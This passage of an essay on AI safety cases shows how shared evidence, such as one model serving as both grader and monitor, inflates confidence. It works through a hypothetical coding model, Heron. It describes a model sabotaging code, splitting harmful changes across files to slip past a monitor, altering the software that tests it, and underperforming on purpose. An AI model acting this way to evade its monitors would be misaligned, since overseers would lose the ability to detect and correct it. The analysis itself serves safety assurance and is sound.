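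Finding shared evidence also requires some of the verification that Cotra wants to put second. Only someone who can read the internal safety case and the records behind it can confirm that three differently titled reports all draw on one batch of transcripts. Outside scientists could produce excellent new evidence for years without discovering this overlap.

The table sets out the public rules side by side. "No rule" refers only to the published text.

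| Document | Reuse across risks | Reuse across models | Treatment of dependence | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Same security controls for three capabilities | Quick tests, with occasional deeper studies to check them | Warns that hacking ability could undermine work on all other risks | Consults outside experts |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Judges all the evidence together | Uses insights from other models and the EU's rule for similar ones | No rule | Optional |
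| OpenAI's training guidelines | One case covers alignment, containment and monitoring | Traces later uses of a misaligned model | Dissenting report, and a pause if a new problem undermines the case | Access for auditors |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Similar measures recur at stricter standards | One analysis may cover a category of models | Warns that AI systems may have manipulated key evidence | At least one reviewer for the most capable models |
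| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | Separate capability levels, including one for misalignment | Assumes later models stay below the critical level until the next tests | No rule for carried-over results | Outside testers examined Gemini 3 Pro |
| EU Code of Practice | Decides on reuse one risk at a time | Allowed if the new model is similarly safe or safer | No rule for carried-over results | Usual, but not needed for similar models |
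| California's SB 53 | No rule | New report for a new or substantially modified model | No rule | Developers disclose how far outsiders took part |

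## How can a safety case show and limit its shared evidence?

The developer should start by recording the origin, original purpose and assumptions of every item of evidence, since checking for double counting requires knowing where each item came from. It can then diagram which claims depend on which items, state any assumption of independence as a sideclaim, and remove items one at a time to see which claims lose their support. If the case relies too heavily on one source, the developer looks for new evidence.

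Suppose Heron's developer wants the model to write code for the company itself. The top claim of the safety case is that Heron will not use this work to tamper with the company's model weights. Three claims support it. The restraint claim is that Heron does not hide harmful changes in its code. The monitoring claim is that the company's monitor would catch such a change before anyone ran the code. The access claim is that a harmful change could not reach the weights even if the monitor missed it. The top claim holds if any one of these is true, so each is a backup in case the others are false.

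The developer has five items of evidence. Several involve Wren, a second AI model that the company uses to check Heron's work.

| Item | Origin | Original purpose | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage test: no harmful changes in 500 coding tasks | Alignment team, with Heron's agent software and Wren as grader | Alignment | Wren recognises sabotage |
| Customer trial: no deliberate harm in 20,000 coding sessions | Product team, with Wren scanning the sessions | Product quality | Wren or the customers notice harm |
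| Planted flaws: the monitor caught 96 out of 100 | Security team, with a monitor that runs on Wren | Catching careless human programmers | Sabotage looks like carelessness |
| Break-in report: Heron got into 4 networks out of 100 | Misuse team, with Heron's agent software | Measuring the risk from criminals | The agent software does not hold Heron back |
| Access audit: Heron's accounts cannot reach the weights | Security team, with no AI involved | Keeping out human intruders | Nobody changes the settings |

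The record should include the evidence's original purpose, because evidence can only be sufficient for a particular purpose. In *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly argue that we can only decide whether evidence is sufficient by considering how well it addresses a specific, explicit claim. For example, catching 96 out of 100 flaws may be an excellent result for a monitor that looks for careless mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about a model that is trying to hide something.

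Software could keep these records. Xiaofei Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026) proposes a standard entry for each test result, containing the property, a description, the metric, the value, the conditions and a link to the logs. A cryptographic hash, which works like a fingerprint, ties the entry to the exact model or dataset. With these entries, a program could detect that Heron's break-in report and system card link to the same logs. It would miss the connection between the developer's break-in tests and the outside firm's, because their logs are separate, unless both teams had listed the agent software among the conditions.

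### Stating independence openly

Next, the developer draws an arrow from each item to every claim it supports. The sabotage test and the customer trial both support the restraint claim, and the developer considers either one sufficient. The customer trial also supports the monitoring claim, because the monitor had already flagged all three harmful mistakes customers reported. The planted flaws support that claim too, and again the developer considers either item sufficient. The access claim needs both of its items, since the audit shows that Heron's own accounts don't lead to the weights and the break-in report suggests that Heron couldn't force its way in.

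The developer is treating the restraint and monitoring claims as backups for each other, so the case needs a sideclaim that no single fault would undermine both. Goal Structuring Notation can include this at an assurance claim point, a black square on a link in the diagram that leads to a separate argument for having confidence in that link. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses one for the claim that a list of hazardous scenarios is complete. A claim of independence should be supported in the same way, because the main argument depends on it just as heavily.

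The sideclaim needs its own evidence. The developer can compare the origins of the items of evidence, then run known harmful changes through both checks and count how many both miss. In Heron's case, comparing the origins is enough to show that the checks are not independent, because the grader and the monitor are both Wren.

### Removing one item at a time

The developer should test each claim by removing individual items of evidence, and also by removing the sources those items share. A claim stands only if it still has enough support from the evidence that remains.

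| Removed | Restraint | Monitoring | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage test | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Customer trial | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Planted flaws | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Break-in report | Stands | Stands | Falls |
| Access audit | Stands | Stands | Falls |
| Everything that relies on Wren | Falls | Falls | Stands |
| Everything that relies on the agent software | Stands | Stands | Falls |

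Two faults are enough to bring down all three claims, because a fault in Wren brings down two and a fault in the agent software brings down the third. Someone who removed only items, as in the first five rows, would have thought the case much stronger than it is. No single item brings down more than one claim, and four of the five would have to fail before all three claims fell.

It is also generous to say that the restraint claim "stands" without the sabotage test. The claim would then rest on a customer trial, and ordinary use reveals little about situations that customers rarely create. A strict reviewer would probably say that the claim falls. It is better to have that disagreement before the release decision, and the exercise forces it because reviewers must judge whether the remaining evidence would have been enough alone.

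The developer can now spend its money on the checks that matter most. Programmers could reread 300 of the 500 coding tasks, chosen at random, without using Wren. At 20 minutes each, this would take 100 hours. If they found no sabotage, the developer could say with 95% confidence that at most three of the 500 tasks contain sabotage that a programmer would recognise, and the restraint claim would still be supported if Wren were faulty. Simultaneous faults in Wren and the agent software would still undermine the whole case. If the developer also repeated the break-in tests with different agent software, it would take three faults rather than two to do so.

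It would also help to know the most confidence each item of evidence can support. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes calculating this ceiling for each source of evidence. A safety case would then be unsound in a precise sense if it claimed more confidence than its combined ceilings allowed. Nobody has yet worked out how to combine the ceilings of different kinds of evidence, and the paper expresses doubt that the idea will work in real safety cases. Any rule for combining them would need a record of sources, since two items that both rely on Wren can't support as much confidence as two that don't.

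### How doubt spreads

Menon, Hawkins and McDermid discuss counter-evidence, meaning evidence that undermines a claim. When someone discredits a test, the developer has to reassess every claim that cites it, and also any other evidence from the same source.

Suppose an engineer discovers the thirty-second cut-off in Heron's agent software. The break-in report cites results from that software, so the access claim is in doubt. The sabotage test used the same software, so the developer has to reopen that too, although no one has found anything wrong with the test itself. The software may have cut short harmful changes that Heron had begun. The customer trial isn't affected because it ran on the customers' own software. The developer should also look for work cancelled because of the discredited result, as happened with the guidance units on Ariane 5.

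An item can sometimes be kept after it is reassessed. If the logs show that no command in the sabotage test ran for more than ten seconds, the cut-off didn't affect that test and its result still holds.

A fault in one tool can also be a reason to doubt other tools built by the same team. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that a team is careful, in which case 2% of its tools are faulty, and a 10% chance that it is careless, in which case 30% are. The reviewer's initial estimate that any given tool is faulty is then 4.8%. After finding one faulty tool, the reviewer should put the chance that the team is careless at 62.5%, and the chance that its next tool is faulty at 19.5%, about four times the initial estimate, even if the two tools share no code. One fault therefore justifies checking much of the team's other work. If the first tool had been sound, the estimate for the next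 would have fallen only slightly, to 4.1%, so one good result is weak evidence about the rest.

OpenAI found that a long-running model misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. This was a reason to doubt other models' clean results on those tests, at least for models that work alone for similarly long periods.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

A developer that waits for counter-evidence may find it too late. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend having challengers deliberately search for defeaters, with the stated goal of finding flaws. They want some challengers to come from outside the company, because developers inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. OpenAI's dissenting report is an internal version of the same idea.

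The search usually turns up more doubts than anyone has time to resolve. Barrett, Fox and colleagues rank them by how much each would reduce confidence in the top claim, how badly it would damage the logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to settle. For Heron, one doubt might be that Wren misses harmful changes split between two files. A programmer could settle this in a day or two by writing fifty examples, so it should rank near the top. But a calculation that treated the restraint and monitoring claims as independent would underestimate the damage and might rank this doubt too low, so the developer should do the removal exercise before ranking the doubts.

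For the probabilities, Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest an automated version of the Delphi method, in which language models play a panel of experts who make and revise estimates. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce than those of a few human experts. However, language models tend to share mistakes, so agreement among ten of them may provide little more evidence than the opinion of one. Treating their estimates as independent would introduce double counting into the method for measuring confidence.

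A counter-case develops doubts into a full argument that the original case does not justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote three counter-cases, arguing that the case relied without justification on its evaluations, on human oversight, and on testing the product without also assuring the organisation and processes behind it.

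Counter-cases are good at exposing shared evidence because they can trace one failure through the whole case. In the Gemini review, the oversight and product-testing counter-cases both lead to the same weak point. A model deployed inside the company might alter the software that tests it, and if AI systems help write the monitors and logs that later oversee AI, the oversight is no longer an independent safeguard. For Heron, a counter-case might begin with a harmful change split between two files. Wren lets it through in the sabotage test, overlooks similar changes in the customer trial, and fails to flag it in live use. A reviewer who checked each item separately might never connect those failures.

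Critics can double count too. The counter-case about evaluations has six parts, and Barrett and colleagues describe each as independently concerning. But one part is that the model may have underperformed on purpose, and another is much the same worry, that the model may have been aware of its situation and chosen not to act on it. Two others object to relying on behavioural tests alone. The six look more like four, though this does little to help the original case, since Barrett and colleagues need only one of them to be strong enough.

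### What outside reviewers can and can't see

The Gemini reviewers began by reading the safety case separately and writing down their doubts before discussing them. Together, these lists already contained many of the concerns that weeks of structured analysis later developed. The reviewers recommend this order because people who talk first tend to converge on the same few problems. When they returned to the lists at the end, they found some points that the structured work had not pursued, such as the case's focus on whether the model could scheme rather than whether it would.

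Having reviewers start separately protects them from each other's influence, but not from a flaw in the evidence they all read. They can check the argument well by reading the developer's documents, but not the measurements behind it. Heron's break-in report omits the cut-off, so any number of excellent reviewers could read it and miss the problem. They could still notice that the tests began outside the network, or that the case lacks an explanation of why the agent software is adequate.

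Barrett and colleagues worked mostly from published documents and had little contact with Google DeepMind. They had no model of the deployed system, no hazard log (the running list of what could go wrong) and no detailed account of the oversight that Gemini would face, so they had to reconstruct what they could. For the strongest kind of review, they recommend letting trusted outsiders run tests, read transcripts, watch the monitors at work and see what happens when they change the prompts. Where that isn't possible, they ask for representative logs, examples of failures and near misses, and evidence that the controls were in use.

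Full access doesn't help if outside testers use the developer's tools. For Heron, the most useful outside test would replace both the agent software and the grader, Wren. If the new results matched the developer's, the reviewer would have good reason to think that neither tool had distorted the developer's results.

### One safety case or several?

Habli and colleagues favour one "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) safety case for the whole system. The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits from the system and who bears its risks. The next level covers each system that uses AI, and the level below that covers the models inside those systems. Habli and colleagues want these levels to inform each other. In one of their examples, an AI system recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Doctors know that a drug that raises blood pressure would be dangerous for someone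 whose blood pressure is already high, so engineers can penalise the model for recommending it. A case that treated the clinical risk and the model's training separately would hide this connection.

Feakins and colleagues also want a single safety case that covers the system's whole life. They object to a proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case" because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. Their example puts deceptive alignment and weapons capabilities in one diagram, with controls for each during development, deployment and afterwards. Elsewhere, they propose deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules, to reduce harmful answers about weapons. They also cite a result in which it cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If models were only learning to look compliant, both arguments would be weaker, and someone who reads about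 both hazards in one document has a fair chance of noticing this.

Developers can instead write a separate case for each risk or claim, as in the templates that followed the work of Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues. The cyber template covers one kind of harm, so specialists in that harm can check it without reading about anything else. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) takes reuse further with patterns that match types of claim to suitable arguments and kinds of evidence. One pattern, for hazards that developers discover only through testing, calls for recent, reproducible evidence with complete coverage. A template like this could easily require the source of each item as well.

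Barrett, Fox and colleagues found that even a seven-component fragment of the cyber template needed 99.3% confidence in each component to reach 95% confidence in the whole. By the same calculation, seventy components would each need about 99.93%. Both figures assume that the components are independent and that every one has to hold. Splitting the case up doesn't avoid the problem if the final decision depends on all the parts, but it does let reviewers concentrate on a few components at a time. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a narrow focus can produce stronger and more detailed evidence.

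But separate cases leave gaps between them. Barrett and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's framework assesses misuse and misalignment as separate risks, so neither assessment covers a person misusing a model that is also misaligned.

Double counting within one claim is easier to see when that claim has its own short document. If the document cites both the system card and the test report, the citations will be close together, and a specialist will probably notice the overlap. But a fault that undermines several claims is easier to miss when the claims are in separate documents. Heron's alignment team would call Wren "the grader" and its security team would call it "the monitor", so readers of either document would see nothing wrong. A single case would contain both descriptions, but they might be a hundred pages apart.

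The best arrangement is probably separate cases that share one record of evidence, with someone responsible for the connections between the cases. The two sides are closer to this than their arguments suggest. The BIG argument is built from linked modules and allows separate safety arguments for parts of a system, such as the ground-based and airborne parts of a navigation system. A search of the shared record for "Wren" would find every item that relies on it, however many documents cite those items. Without such a record, putting everything in one document would help less than supporters of that approach hope.

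### What it costs

Zhao argues that companies can't apply a certification process that takes years to models they update weekly or even daily. Outside review is slow too. A single round of the Gemini review took three months, and the safety case it examined was meant to cover immediate successors for only four months. If the review had started the day the case was published, it would have left one month to act on the findings.

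The record and the removal exercise take relatively little work, especially if software fills in most of the record as tests run. For a new model, the developer can keep the structure and reopen only the items whose assumptions have changed. New evidence takes more work, so developers should gather it first where several claims share a source. A second test of the access audit would strengthen Heron's case less than a check that doesn't use Wren.

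The evidence in a safety case cannot be completely independent. Every behavioural test of Heron tests the same model, and if Heron recognises tests, that could affect all of them. British safety regulation offers a sensible standard for deciding when to stop reducing the overlap. Feakins and colleagues describe the principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The person responsible may accept the remaining risk if the burden of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer could treat shared evidence in the same way, provided that it names the shared source, estimates what would happen if that source failed, and has someone accept the risk in writing.

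Heron's developer may decide it can't afford a second monitor this year or afford to pay programmers to reread the sabotage test. It can still stop presenting the restraint and monitoring claims as backups for each other, and describe them as one line of defence that depends on Wren. This costs nothing and gives the people deciding whether to use Heron a more accurate idea of the risk.
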